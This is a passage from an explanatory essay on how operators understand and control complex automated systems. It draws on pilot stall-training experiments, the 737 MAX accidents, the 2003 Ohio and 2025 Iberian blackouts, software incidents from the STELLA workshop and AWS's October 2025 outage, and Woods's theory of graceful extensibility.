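The scoring was strict. For example, a pilot failed the second step by pushing the nose down while also steering hard to level the wings. All 20 pilots recovered from both stalls without exceeding a critical safety limit, and surprise increased the average loss of height only from about 1,500 feet to 1,700. Some of the difference may have come from looking away rather than from surprise. The experiment shows that surprise made pilots less likely to follow a procedure they had just practised, but most of the deviations here did little harm.

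Training could prepare pilots better if it were less predictable. In a 2018 experiment at Delft University of Technology, 20 airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft. Half of them knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times before moving on to the next. The other half faced the same kinds of failure in mixed order, with varying wind and timing, and had to work out what was wrong. Both groups flew for about half an hour.

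The test that followed combined failures in a new way. One engine lost most of its power during takeoff, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots then had to land, which they had not practised with these failures. An aircraft with one strong engine and one weak one tends to turn and roll towards the weak side. The control surfaces can counter this at high speed, but not at low speed with the strong engine at full power. A pilot who is getting too slow will naturally add power, which makes the roll worse. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air, and three of them responded by adding power.

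In another test, the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low. The two groups took about equally long to identify this fault, which had nothing to do with engines or rudders, and about equally long to identify the engine failure in the main test. Varied practice therefore seems to have taught a principle that pilots could apply to a new combination of faults, rather than a general skill at handling surprises. If that is right, it supports Bainbridge's idea of training strategies instead of fixed responses, but trainers still have to choose the right principles to teach. The groups were small. The pilots also took the test shortly after practising, so it is unclear how long the advantage would last.

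After Air France 447 and other accidents, regulators required pilots to practise recovering from stalls in simulators. Some instructors worried that letting trainees fly past the alarms into a stall would teach them to ignore alarms. Landman, Mol and colleagues, in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* (2023), tested this with 40 airline pilots. Half slowed the aircraft themselves until it reached a set stage of the stall, such as a certain alarm or a steep roll, then recovered. The others started each exercise at that stage and recovered immediately.

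In a surprise stall afterwards, the pilots who had flown past the alarms and watched stalls develop reacted in 2.4 seconds on average and the others in 2.5, which was not a significant difference. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how much they moved the controls or how stressed they felt. Those who had flown past the alarms pushed the nose down somewhat more gently, felt more time pressure and seemed slightly better at recognising a stall. Four pilots from the other group mistook the shaking caused by excessive speed for a stall, while none from the first group did. Air France's pilot may have made the opposite mistake and taken the shaking of a stall for a sign of excessive speed.

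Landman and colleagues concluded that seeing a stall develop helps pilots, but the evidence is weak because they made many comparisons without correcting for the number. With ten independent comparisons, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The similar reaction times offer the worried instructors some reassurance, though a small difference could go undetected in groups of 20.

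Another approach is to give pilots something safe to do before they understand the problem. In an experiment described by the Flight Safety Foundation, trainers taught some crews a set of callouts: bring the nose to the horizon, set power to 80 percent, level the wings, and only then analyse what is wrong and decide what to do. Like the symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants, the first three steps don't depend on a diagnosis. They would probably have prevented the climb on Air France 447. They work less well if the automation keeps causing the problem.

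### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS. It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor showed that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

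Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It reasoned that if MCAS moved the stabiliser by mistake, pilots would recognise a "runaway stabiliser", a fault they already had a procedure for, and switch off the electric motor that moves it. Boeing assumed they would react within about four seconds.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 soon after takeoff from Jakarta. Pilots had usually practised for a runaway stabiliser that moved continuously, but MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts, stopping when the pilot countered it and starting again a few seconds later. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagree, so the crew faced several apparent problems at once. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over the controls, and neither pilot used the switches that would have stopped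 it. All 189 people on board died.

The night before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They did not know about MCAS either, but with a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor and landed safely. The written response could therefore work even when the crew did not know the cause, but only if somebody recognised the situation, which nobody did on the next flight.

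After the accident, Boeing and the US regulator reminded pilots of the procedure, and airlines learned that MCAS existed. On 10 March 2019 the same sequence began on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Its crew did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. The motor was then switched on again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died. Leaving MCAS out of the manuals therefore explains only part of what went wrong, because even pilots who knew about it had a response that was hard to carry out in the conditions they faced.

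Regulators grounded the 737 MAX around the world. Boeing added training and changed MCAS so that it compared both sensors, acted only once per event, and left the pilot enough control to overcome it. The software changes made safety depend less on how fast a crew could understand the problem.

### Safer flying with gaps in understanding

The airlines' safety record is the strongest evidence against the idea that automation makes complex systems harder to control. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has calculated a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight. Worldwide, it was 1 in 350,000 boardings from 1968 to 1977, 1 in 7.9 million from 2008 to 2017, and 1 in 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. Flying was about 39 times safer in the last period than in the first, even though the last includes both 737 MAX accidents. The International Air Transport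 Association counted seven fatal accidents among 40.6 million flights in 2024, a worse year than 2023.

Over the same decades, flight computers went from rare to almost universal. They were only one of the improvements that reduced deaths, but such a large and long-lasting fall would be hard to explain if automation had made pilots much worse at controlling aircraft overall.

Pilots can understand their aircraft less and still fly more safely if they need that understanding less often. Suppose crews of older aircraft faced 100 dangerous situations per million flights and mishandled 1 percent of them, causing one accident. If newer aircraft prevent 95 of those situations and crews mishandle 5 percent of the rest, there are 0.25 accidents per million flights. Crews are five times as likely to mishandle a dangerous situation, but accidents fall by three-quarters. The newer aircraft would be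 as dangerous as the older ones if crews mishandled 20 percent of the remaining situations.

These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones over the decades. The kinds of accidents that remain might offer some evidence. According to Boeing figures cited by Landman and colleagues, loss of control in flight had become the largest category of fatal accidents by 2016. This fits the example, but loss of control could also have become the largest category because the others shrank faster, even if pilots are as good as ever.

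The airline record contradicts the claim that growing automation has made control worse overall. But Sarter and Woods's experiment and the accidents are good evidence for the narrower claim that pilots have gaps in their understanding that can be fatal in rare situations. It is unknown whether those gaps are larger than the ones pilots had in the 1960s.

Airlines also have an advantage that operators of many complex systems lack, because they fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft. If a strange fault occurs once in a million flights, a pilot who makes 10,000 flights in a career has about a 1 percent chance of ever encountering it, but the world's airlines will encounter it about 40 times a year. If crews report the fault and engineers act on the reports, one crew's surprise can lead to a new procedure, simulator exercise or design change for all the others. This process can fail. Earlier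 problems with airspeed probes did not prepare the crew of Air France 447, and the lessons drawn from the first 737 MAX accident did not prevent the second four months later. But operators of a one-of-a-kind system, such as a national power grid, have no identical systems to learn from.

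## The blackouts of 2003 and 2025

Grid operators must keep frequency, voltage and line loading within limits. Frequency, normally 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America, falls when customers draw more power than generators supply, and it is nearly the same throughout a connected network. Voltage is more local, so it can be too high in one province and normal in the next. A line loaded with too much current heats up, stretches and sags towards the ground. Operators in any one control room cannot see all of this for the whole network, because large grids cross company and national borders and each control room mainly monitors its own area. Operators of the high-voltage lines also get few readings from the lower-voltage local networks, where rooftop solar panels connect.

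### An hour to act in Ohio

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 began at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. Its controllers relied on software that alerted them when a line or power station failed. The alarms stopped working shortly after 14:14, and nothing on the screens showed it. For over an hour the controllers took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

The Midwest Independent System Operator, which oversaw reliability across the region, might have noticed the trouble. It had a monitoring tool that estimated the state of the network every few minutes and checked whether the grid could survive losing another line. Around midday, an analyst turned off the automatic runs to fix a bad input and forgot to turn them back on. The tool was not fully working again until 16:04.

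The main events are set out in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's computer failures begin |
| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line fails |
| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line fails |
| 15:41 | The Star-South Canton line fails |
| 15:39 to 16:08 | Smaller lines in northern Ohio fail one after another |
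| 16:05:57 | The Sammis-Star line disconnects |
| 16:10 to 16:12 | The north-eastern grid breaks into separate islands |

The lines that failed at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41 had all sagged onto overgrown trees, though none was carrying more than its emergency limit. Their current shifted to other lines and overloaded them. An automatic relay then disconnected the Sammis-Star line because it registered the heavy current and low voltage as a short circuit, although there was none. After that the collapse spread too fast for anyone to stop. An estimated 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power, and the grid lost 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand.

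The controllers had 61 minutes between the first line failure and the loss of Sammis-Star. The Task Force concluded that the blackout was preventable. Its investigators calculated that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star disconnected would have been enough. That is about 2 percent of the demand eventually lost.

FirstEnergy's controllers had mainly lost information. However well they understood the grid, they could not respond to a line failure they didn't know about. Staff at other utilities and power stations did call to report failed lines and odd readings, but the controllers saw no alarms and discounted most of these calls. Their mental model of the alarm software was wrong, since it did not occur to them that the software could fail silently.

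The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also lists "inadequate system understanding", which had nothing to do with the computers, as a separate cause from inadequate awareness of the situation on the day. FirstEnergy had not properly studied how easily the voltage around Cleveland could collapse. With working alarms, its controllers would have known that the lines were out, but to justify deliberately cutting off power to part of the city, they would also have had to know how weak the area was. Even so, the 2003 blackout is weak evidence that the grid had become too complex to understand, because ordinary studies could have revealed the weakness and trimming the trees would have kept the lines in service.

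### Why voltage can rise when lines carry less

In Ohio the danger was low voltage, but in Spain and Portugal in 2025 it was high voltage. Both depend on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Voltage rises where equipment produces more reactive power than other equipment absorbs, and falls where equipment such as most motors absorbs more than is produced.

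A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that the amount a line produces is nearly constant, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. Suppose a line always produces 100 units and absorbs 100 when fully loaded. If controllers connect an identical line beside it, each carries half the current and absorbs only 25 units. The pair now produces 200 units and absorbs 50, and the surplus of 150 pushes the voltage up, even though customers are using as much power as before.

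Grid controllers can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. In Spain they did this by hand, whereas conventional power stations can adjust their absorption automatically and continuously. Most Spanish wind and solar plants could not do this, because the rules required them to operate at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output regardless of the voltage. According to *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), cutting a plant's output by 500 MW at a typical setting removes about 100 megavars of absorption. The voltage therefore rises even if it is already too high.

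### What controllers did about the oscillations

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. About 55 million people lost power, and demand fell by over 30,000 MW. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators, which published its final report in March 2026.

In the half hour before the collapse, there were two periods of oscillation, when power surged back and forth through the grid. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, with 0.63 cycles a second, and Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at a solar plant. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was slower, with about one cycle every five seconds, as generators in Spain and Portugal swung against those in eastern Europe. Engineers knew the slower kind well, and the Spanish and French grid companies had an agreed protocol for it.

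Controllers reduced exports to France, reconnected ten 400-kilovolt (kV) lines inside Spain, and switched the direct-current link with France to a constant flow. They also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage dipped during the oscillations. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) confirms that the protocol's measures damped the oscillations and also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range.

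The extra lines raised the voltage, as in the example of two lines. Controllers reduced exports by turning down solar plants in the south, which left the lines more lightly loaded and meant the plants absorbed less reactive power. Disconnecting the reactors reduced absorption further. Bialek calls the direct cause "overlooked interactions" between the oscillations and the voltage. The protocol worked against the oscillations but left the grid more exposed to high voltage.

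It is harder to establish whether the controllers understood this at the time. The American research institute EPRI reviewed the earlier investigations and some of the measurements, and its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. In one ten-minute period, controllers disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the settings of a direct-current link. Software that predicts the effects of such changes typically runs every five to fifteen minutes. Even if it ran every five minutes, the controllers would have made about a dozen changes between predictions. EPRI does not know which tools Spain's controllers had or what the tools showed.

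EPRI also suggests that experienced controllers formed their mental models on grids dominated by large spinning generators, and that these models are an incomplete guide to grids with many solar and wind plants. That would be a clear case of correct knowledge becoming outdated because the system changed. But the review includes no test of what the controllers knew, and two companies that own power stations, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for it.

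Some of its evidence, however, indicates that the controllers understood part of the problem. In recorded phone calls with a local network company, they said that the south was short of power stations that could control voltage, and that the market's order of dispatch, in which cheaper plants run first, was an obstacle to getting more. They may have believed they lacked the authority to fix this. EPRI asks why nobody started hydroelectric plants, which can begin running quickly and help with both oscillations and voltage, but found no answer in the public reports.

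### The last minute and a half

By 12:32 the oscillations had died down and the voltage was below 420 kV. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Before the larger disconnections began, smaller wind and solar plants lost another 208 MW for unknown reasons, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, and some rooftop panels disconnected automatically because of high voltage.

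| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

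Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and made more plants disconnect. The group near Granada alone had been absorbing 165 megavars. Albustami and Taha note that the main grid there was at 417.9 kV just before the group disconnected, well within Spain's limit. The voltage was probably too high on the other side of a transformer, where the protective equipment measured it. A controller watching only the 400 kV grid would have seen a normal reading.

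The rules also left almost no margin for error. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while power plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without waiting for a brief spike to pass.

About 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and controllers had no time to connect the rest by hand. The panel judged manual control too slow for the final 38 seconds. In a section of its final report, reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (gruizlegal, 2026), the panel notes that the voltage was more than 10 percent too high for only 16 seconds, while the official definition of an incident requires a voltage violation to last over 30 seconds.

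The grid was so tightly coupled that no one could have stopped the collapse once it had begun, however good their mental model. Understanding could have helped only earlier, when controllers were choosing how to damp the oscillations or planners were deciding which power stations to run. Even the investigators don't fully understand the last minute. Bialek writes that the causes of many disconnections are still unknown because the smaller plants are poorly monitored.

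### Why the automatic defences did not work

When a shortage of generation pulls the frequency of a European grid too low, relays automatically cut off customers in blocks until demand matches supply again. On 28 April, so many generators disconnected that the frequency fell, and the relays in Spain and Portugal responded as designed.

But the customers had been absorbing reactive power and keeping the lines loaded. According to Bialek, cutting them off raised the voltage further and made more generators disconnect. The panel found that the defence plans could not stop the collapse because excess voltage was causing it. More spinning generators to slow the fall in frequency would not have prevented the collapse either, according to the final report, quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

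A defence that responds to low frequency whatever the cause resembles the symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants. Such a response works only if it suits every likely cause. In terms of requisite variety, the scheme had one response for disturbances that needed different ones, and frequency alone could not distinguish them.

The panel describes the blackout as the first of its kind in Europe, but its contributing factors were already known. EPRI reports that on 22 April, six days before the blackout, the voltage in south-western Spain jumped by around 20 kV in less than two minutes, passing 440 kV in places, and that some large users were disconnected. EPRI (2025) also pointed out that Spanish rules had for years required renewable plants to be capable of controlling voltage, though the capability was not used. Engineers had therefore anticipated rapid voltage changes and had a remedy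 available, but they apparently had not anticipated, or had not prepared for, a chain reaction across the whole country.

### Who should have controlled the voltage?

Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, blames the generators. Red Eléctrica (2025) says its reactors worked correctly but could not replace the rapid voltage control that some power stations were required to provide. The large electricity companies blame Red Eléctrica. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the president of their association, Marina Serrano, criticises it for running the grid that day with the year's lowest level of conventional generation, despite earlier warnings about voltage. One of the two power stations scheduled to control voltage in the south-west had dropped out the night before, and Red Eléctrica had not replaced it.

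Renewable energy associations offered a different defence in a statement published by Strategic Energy (2025), saying that the law at the time did not allow renewable energy companies to take part in voltage control.

The Spanish government's committee blamed the blackout on insufficient capacity to control voltage, the oscillations, and "apparently improper" disconnections of power plants, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. The government also rejected claims that Spain's reliance on renewable energy had exposed the grid to a blackout (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026).

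The panel's findings partly support both Red Eléctrica and the electricity companies. Several large conventional generators failed to provide the required reactive power for at least 75 percent of the time. But the rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and set no financial penalty for falling short. The panel's simulations also showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the chain reaction, regardless of who should have supplied it. The panel, which included a representative of Red Eléctrica, did not assign liability. In April 2026 Spain's markets regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" infringements and against power companies for "serious" ones. Red Eléctrica denies wrongdoing.

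These disputes are mostly about duties, and the parties largely agree on the physics, so the blackout is a less clear example of a system nobody could understand. Understanding the danger would have led to action only if somebody also had the authority and equipment to act, and a reason to pay for it.

### How the lights came back on

Portugal's grid was fully restored by 0:22 the next morning, less than 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's by about 4:00, less than 16 hours after it. In 2003, parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The grids and power stations were different, so these times don't show on their own whether planning was better in 2025. Ontario, for instance, relied heavily on nuclear reactors, some of which took days to restart.

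Restarting a grid after a total blackout is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start. Controllers can begin with the few that don't, often hydroelectric plants, and build small islands of supply around them, matching demand to generation before joining the islands together. They can also bring in power from a neighbouring country. Spain used both methods, with three main restoration areas and power from France and Morocco.

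Local restarts failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalucía and several other areas, and controllers had to bring power in from neighbouring zones. Some of the plants meant to start on their own had trouble doing so, and some local network companies and generators lost their phone systems. The CNMC's inquiry found out-of-date plans and failures at power stations (Qué!, *La investigación del apagón de la CNMC*, 2026). The regulator also warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, 2026).

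The recovery still owed much to prepared plans, mainly because they offered more than one way to restore supply, so controllers did not have to invent another method when a local restart failed. The automatic disconnection of the lines to France was also a planned defence, and it probably helped keep the French grid running, so France could send power back. But doubling Spain's links abroad would not have sped up the recovery, Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters, according to The Sun Malaysia.

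Restoration plans also have an advantage over plans for preventing accidents, because they start from a dead grid, which is easy to recognise, and much of the work is the same whatever caused the blackout. The oscillation protocol had to work in a live grid that was changing from minute to minute, where a correct action could create a new problem. The blackout shows that planning can be very useful after an unanticipated event, even when it failed to prevent the event.

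### What had changed by late 2026

After the 2003 blackout, the Task Force's main recommendation was mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties, and the US Congress passed a law to create them in 2005. The European panel, whose recommendations are voluntary, wants grid companies to automate shunt reactors, monitor oscillations and fast voltage changes more closely, and redesign automatic defences to deal with high voltage. It also wants Spain to keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, and calls for realistic restart tests and joint exercises at least every three years.

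Albustami and Taha developed a warning method that predicts whether the next disconnection or switching action would push the voltage too high at any plant's protective equipment. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node network that reproduced the Iberian chain reaction, it flagged every event that made other plants disconnect within the time it covered. To use it, a control room would need data on local networks and protection settings, some of which investigators struggled to obtain even after the blackout.

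Emergency planning has progressed more slowly. On 1 October 2026 the European Commission opened a case against Spain for not updating its blackout response plan, which was due in January, according to RTVE's *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta* (2026).

Spain has gone furthest in using renewable plants to control voltage. Acosta (2026) reports in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables* that Red Eléctrica had authorised 15 gigawatts of renewable capacity to do so by the end of October 2026, up by 5 gigawatts in three months. Another 17.5 gigawatts of eligible capacity had yet to be authorised. The authorised plants can adjust voltage automatically, without waiting for a person to switch a reactor. But they also add automatic controls that can interact with one another, and faulty controls at a solar plant seem to have started the faster oscillation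 on 28 April.

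## Internet services and the engineers who repair them, from 2017

Large websites and online services change faster than a power grid and are harder to observe. Their engineers may make hundreds of updates in a day. The services usually also depend on software and computers that belong to other companies, which make their own changes. Engineers can't look at the system directly, so they see only what their screens show and have to infer the rest from their mental models.

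They also have some advantages over reactor crews. They can often undo a change, and they have detailed records of what the software did and in what order.

### Three incidents at a workshop

In March 2017 about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University met in New York to discuss how engineers cope with complexity. The workshop and its report became known as STELLA, after a winter storm that stranded many of the participants. The SNAFUcatchers, the consortium behind the workshop, asked each company's team to present one incident. The discussion produced six themes: incident reviews, blame and punishment, the cost of coordinating a response, better displays, tools that depend on the system they are meant to repair, and hidden weaknesses that participants called dark debt.

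One incident began when engineers were setting up a single test server. They changed its installation instructions to require the newest version of Apache, a program that delivers web pages, and believed this could not affect anything else. But several hundred other servers followed the same instructions and installed the new version in batches, ten minutes apart. The new version failed to start. The engineers had to work out how many machines the site could lose while they looked for the cause, and some of their monitoring tools also depended on Apache. The site stayed up because automatic updates were broken on a few servers, which kept running the old version.

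In another incident, a service that hundreds of teams used to build and test their programs stopped responding. Restarting it helped only briefly. The engineers suspected a message system that an outside company hosted for them, but the company assured them that it was working. The engineers moved to a new copy of the message system anyway, and the service recovered. Normally they would have used the broken service itself to make this change, but they had prepared another way to do it.

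### Why every command took minutes

The remaining incident involved a group of servers that normally started reliably but had become extremely slow. On the main server, even listing the files in a folder took minutes. The engineers found nothing unusual in the servers or the network. They switched to a backup server, which worked well at first but then slowed down too. They began to prepare for a major outage.

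The trouble came from a program on the receiving end of the main server's records. The server sent a log of its activity to a program called Logstash, which had begun to behave erratically and accepted messages only now and then. The effects spread backwards:

1. Messages for Logstash piled up on the main server until the space for outgoing messages was full.
2. The server's own logging program could not send its messages, so it began to stall.
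3. A keystroke recorder on the server tried to write every command to the log before the command could run.
4. Each command therefore hung until the recorder gave up waiting.

When the engineers stopped Logstash, the server finished starting. They had not considered a cause so far downstream until late in the incident.

The fault also made its own diagnosis harder. If each command takes two minutes, a check that needs 15 commands takes half an hour, and every command adds another message to the blocked log. The company had installed the recorder, which contributed to this incident, partly to supply timelines for incident reviews.

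The SNAFUcatchers use the term "strange loop" for a part of a system that depends on the function it provides, and they found such loops in all three incidents. The loops cause little trouble on ordinary days, but during a failure they can leave people without the tools they need to understand or repair the system.

### Surprise and dark debt

All three incidents arose from interactions nobody had anticipated. The weaknesses had existed for weeks or months before something minor, such as setting up a test server, activated them. Queues and backup machines absorbed the trouble at first but eventually reached their limits. In each case the engineers, though experts on their own systems, discovered dependencies they had not known about.

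The SNAFUcatchers think such incidents are often fundamental surprises, which overturn people's beliefs, rather than situational ones. *Outmaneuvering Complexity in Worlds of Surprise* (Alderson, 2019) illustrates the difference with a lottery. Winning with a ticket is a situational surprise, while winning without having bought one is fundamental. A forecast of the winning numbers would prepare the ticket holder, but a person without a ticket would have no reason to look at it.

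The distinction is less clear in software. The engineers in the Logstash incident presumably knew that one program can make another wait. They didn't know that these particular programs were linked that way, so the incident showed that their beliefs about the server were wrong, but not their general understanding of computers.

Dark debt is a variation on technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but require extra work later. Programmers know about technical debt when they take it on and can remove it by rewriting the code, but dark debt is a weakness in the connections between parts that nobody recognises until an incident reveals it. The SNAFUcatchers list ten earlier failures that fit the description, including those at Knight Capital in 2012 and Delta in 2016, and conclude that no specific countermeasure exists.

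That conclusion is too strong. An engineer who had deliberately slowed Logstash would probably have discovered that commands on the main server hung. The term also covers any weakness in the connections that people happened to miss, so a list of examples can't show that these weaknesses were impossible to find.

The companies chose which incidents to present, and all three teams had managed to limit the damage. The workshop therefore shows how such incidents can happen, but not how common they are or what distinguishes the teams that fail. Engineers are also more likely to present an incident that surprised them, so it means little that all three incidents were surprising.

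### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, a database service failed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. The disruption lasted over 14 hours. It made the messaging app Signal unavailable for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains the causes in detail.

Programs find the DynamoDB database by looking up its name in an address record, which lists the machines that can take requests. The service has hundreds of thousands of these records, so software keeps them up to date. One program writes plans for what each record should contain. Three copies of another program apply the plans, working independently so that updates continue if one fails. Before starting on a plan, a copy checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force. After finishing,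 it deletes plans that are much older than the one it just applied.

That night, one copy was unusually slow. The table shows how it collided with another, using invented plan numbers.

| Step | What happened | Plan in force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The slow copy checks that plan 10 is newer than plan 9, then runs into delays | 9 |
| 2 | A fast copy applies plan 30 and starts deleting old plans | 30 |
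| 3 | The slow copy applies plan 10 without checking again | 10 |
| 4 | The fast copy deletes plan 10 because it is so old | None |

The address record was now empty, so programs could not connect to the database. The deletion also prevented the updating software from applying any more plans, and engineers had to fix the problem by hand. Each rule made sense on its own, as the two booksellers' pricing formulas did. Checking once is enough if updates are always quick, and deleting old plans is harmless if none of them is in use.

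The engineers traced the failure to the address records within 50 minutes and had restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time. But the database's return set off a second failure, in the software that manages AWS's physical servers. This software must regularly renew a lease on each server, and a server without a lease can't start new virtual machines. Renewal depends on the database, so leases had been expiring for more than two hours. The software now tried to restore so many leases at once that the attempts timed out before finishing.

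Waiting would not have helped. Suppose a manager handles 100 requests a minute, in order of arrival, and each expires after 10 minutes. It can handle 1,000 waiting requests in time. If 5,000 arrive together, 4,000 expire, and each triggers a new request at the back of the queue. The manager then spends 40 minutes on the expired requests, by which time the new ones have expired too. It stays fully busy but achieves nothing until somebody empties the queue and lets requests in more slowly.

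AWS writes that there was "no established operational recovery procedure" for the problem with the leases. For the empty address record, it mentions manual repair but not whether the engineers had instructions for it. Engineers tried several ways to restore the leases, taking care not to cause further problems. At 4:14 they limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the managers, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 all the leases were back.

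The delay had created a backlog of network settings, so new virtual machines went into service before they could communicate properly. As a result, automatic health checks failed on working equipment, and the software removed it from service. Engineers switched off this automatic removal at 9:36 to restore capacity. The outage lasted 14 and a half hours, about 12 of them after engineers had repaired the original fault. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy.

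AWS's customer support site failed in a way its designers had only partly foreseen. The site moved to another region as planned, and it could bypass the system that holds account information if that system failed to respond properly. But the system returned invalid answers that the site accepted, which blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases.

The outage is good evidence that a fixed set of procedures can fail to cover a problem, even at a company with great experience and resources. It is weaker evidence about how well the engineers understood the system, because they found an effective response to the lease problem in less than two hours and AWS does not describe what they believed in the meantime. A better mental model might have saved much of that time, or they may have spent most of it on sensible precautions.

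### Combining partial models

Woods' theorem concerns a single agent, but engineers usually repair large services in teams. The main reply to the claim that operators lose their understanding is that no individual needs a complete model if the team can combine partial models and revise them quickly. The STELLA report includes the remark that engineers' collective "skill is in being able to update our model efficiently and appropriately".

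*Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response* examines this process in chat logs from four incidents in the consortium's database. In one, a website and several of its internal services became slow before dawn. The engineers on call suspected a fault in a memory cache, among other things. A network engineer with access to better measurements ruled this out and found unusually heavy traffic on the link between the company's two data centres. Another engineer remembered that somebody had changed the backups earlier that week so that each data centre sent its copies to the other. The backups ran weekly, so the change had done no harm until then. The engineers found the explanation by combining the network measurements with their colleague's knowledge of the change.

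In another incident, a small share of requests to a website disappeared without triggering the normal alarms. Engineers had recently added a rule that diverted some traffic to test machines. This had reactivated an old rule, which sent requests to a machine that no longer existed. A network engineer removed both rules and the errors stopped, but the team never agreed on why the rules had interacted. Engineers can sometimes repair a system without fully understanding the fault, especially when they can undo a change.

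Sharing the work covers components more easily than the connections between them. If one engineer can keep up with 200 of a system's 1,000 components, as in the earlier example, five engineers can cover them all. But only 99,500 of the system's 499,500 pairs of components, about 20 percent, fall within a single engineer's area. For every pair to have an engineer who knows both components, at least six engineers would have to know each component, which takes a team of at least 30. Most pairs don't matter if the system is modular, but the STELLA incidents came from obscure links between distant parts, which a division of labour is most likely to miss.

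Combining knowledge also takes time and attention. Experts usually join an incident after the easy remedies have failed, and they need to know what their colleagues have already tried. The colleagues who can tell them are busy with the repair. Stopping to explain slows the diagnosis, but the newcomers can't help much without an explanation. In one STELLA incident the chat system also failed, and the engineers had to use the telephone. The companies had mixed results with automation meant to help people coordinate, though this was years before AI agents began to diagnose outages.

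In the chat logs, teams combine what they know, but engineers resolved both of the incidents described in detail, and the study did not compare teams with individuals. Nuclear crews in the 1994 simulator study also corrected bad explanations when another member proposed a better one. But teams can share a mistake, as when the supervisors accepted the wrong explanation for the alarms from the burst pipeline near Marshall, Michigan. Adding people helps only if they know different things and are willing to disagree.

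### Woods's theory of graceful extensibility

Resilience engineering is the study of how organisations keep working when something surprises them. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, distinguishes this from two more familiar kinds of resilience: recovering after a setback and withstanding a wider range of disruptions. In Woods's terms, a system is brittle if it collapses suddenly when events push it past its limits. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch at those limits by finding new resources, methods or priorities. It is one form of adaptive capacity, the ability to change how a system is run in circumstances people did not plan for.

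In this theory, operators are part of the system. Surfing Complexity's *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) explains that when people improvise a repair for a completely new failure, the system has adapted, even though nobody designed it for that failure.

In 2018 Woods presented the theory as ten "proto-theorems" that follow from the assumptions that resources are always finite and change never stops. In an Increment interview titled *Dr. David D. Woods*, he argues that surprises are therefore certain, because the limits of what a system can handle keep moving.

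Woods says to watch saturation, the share of its capacity to respond that a system has already used. Suppose a company has six engineers who can deal with incidents, and each incident takes two. The company can handle three incidents at once. A competitor with two engineers does equally well on most days, at a third of the cost, but has nobody left if a second incident begins during the first. Managers who judge by ordinary days will see the first company's four extra engineers as waste.

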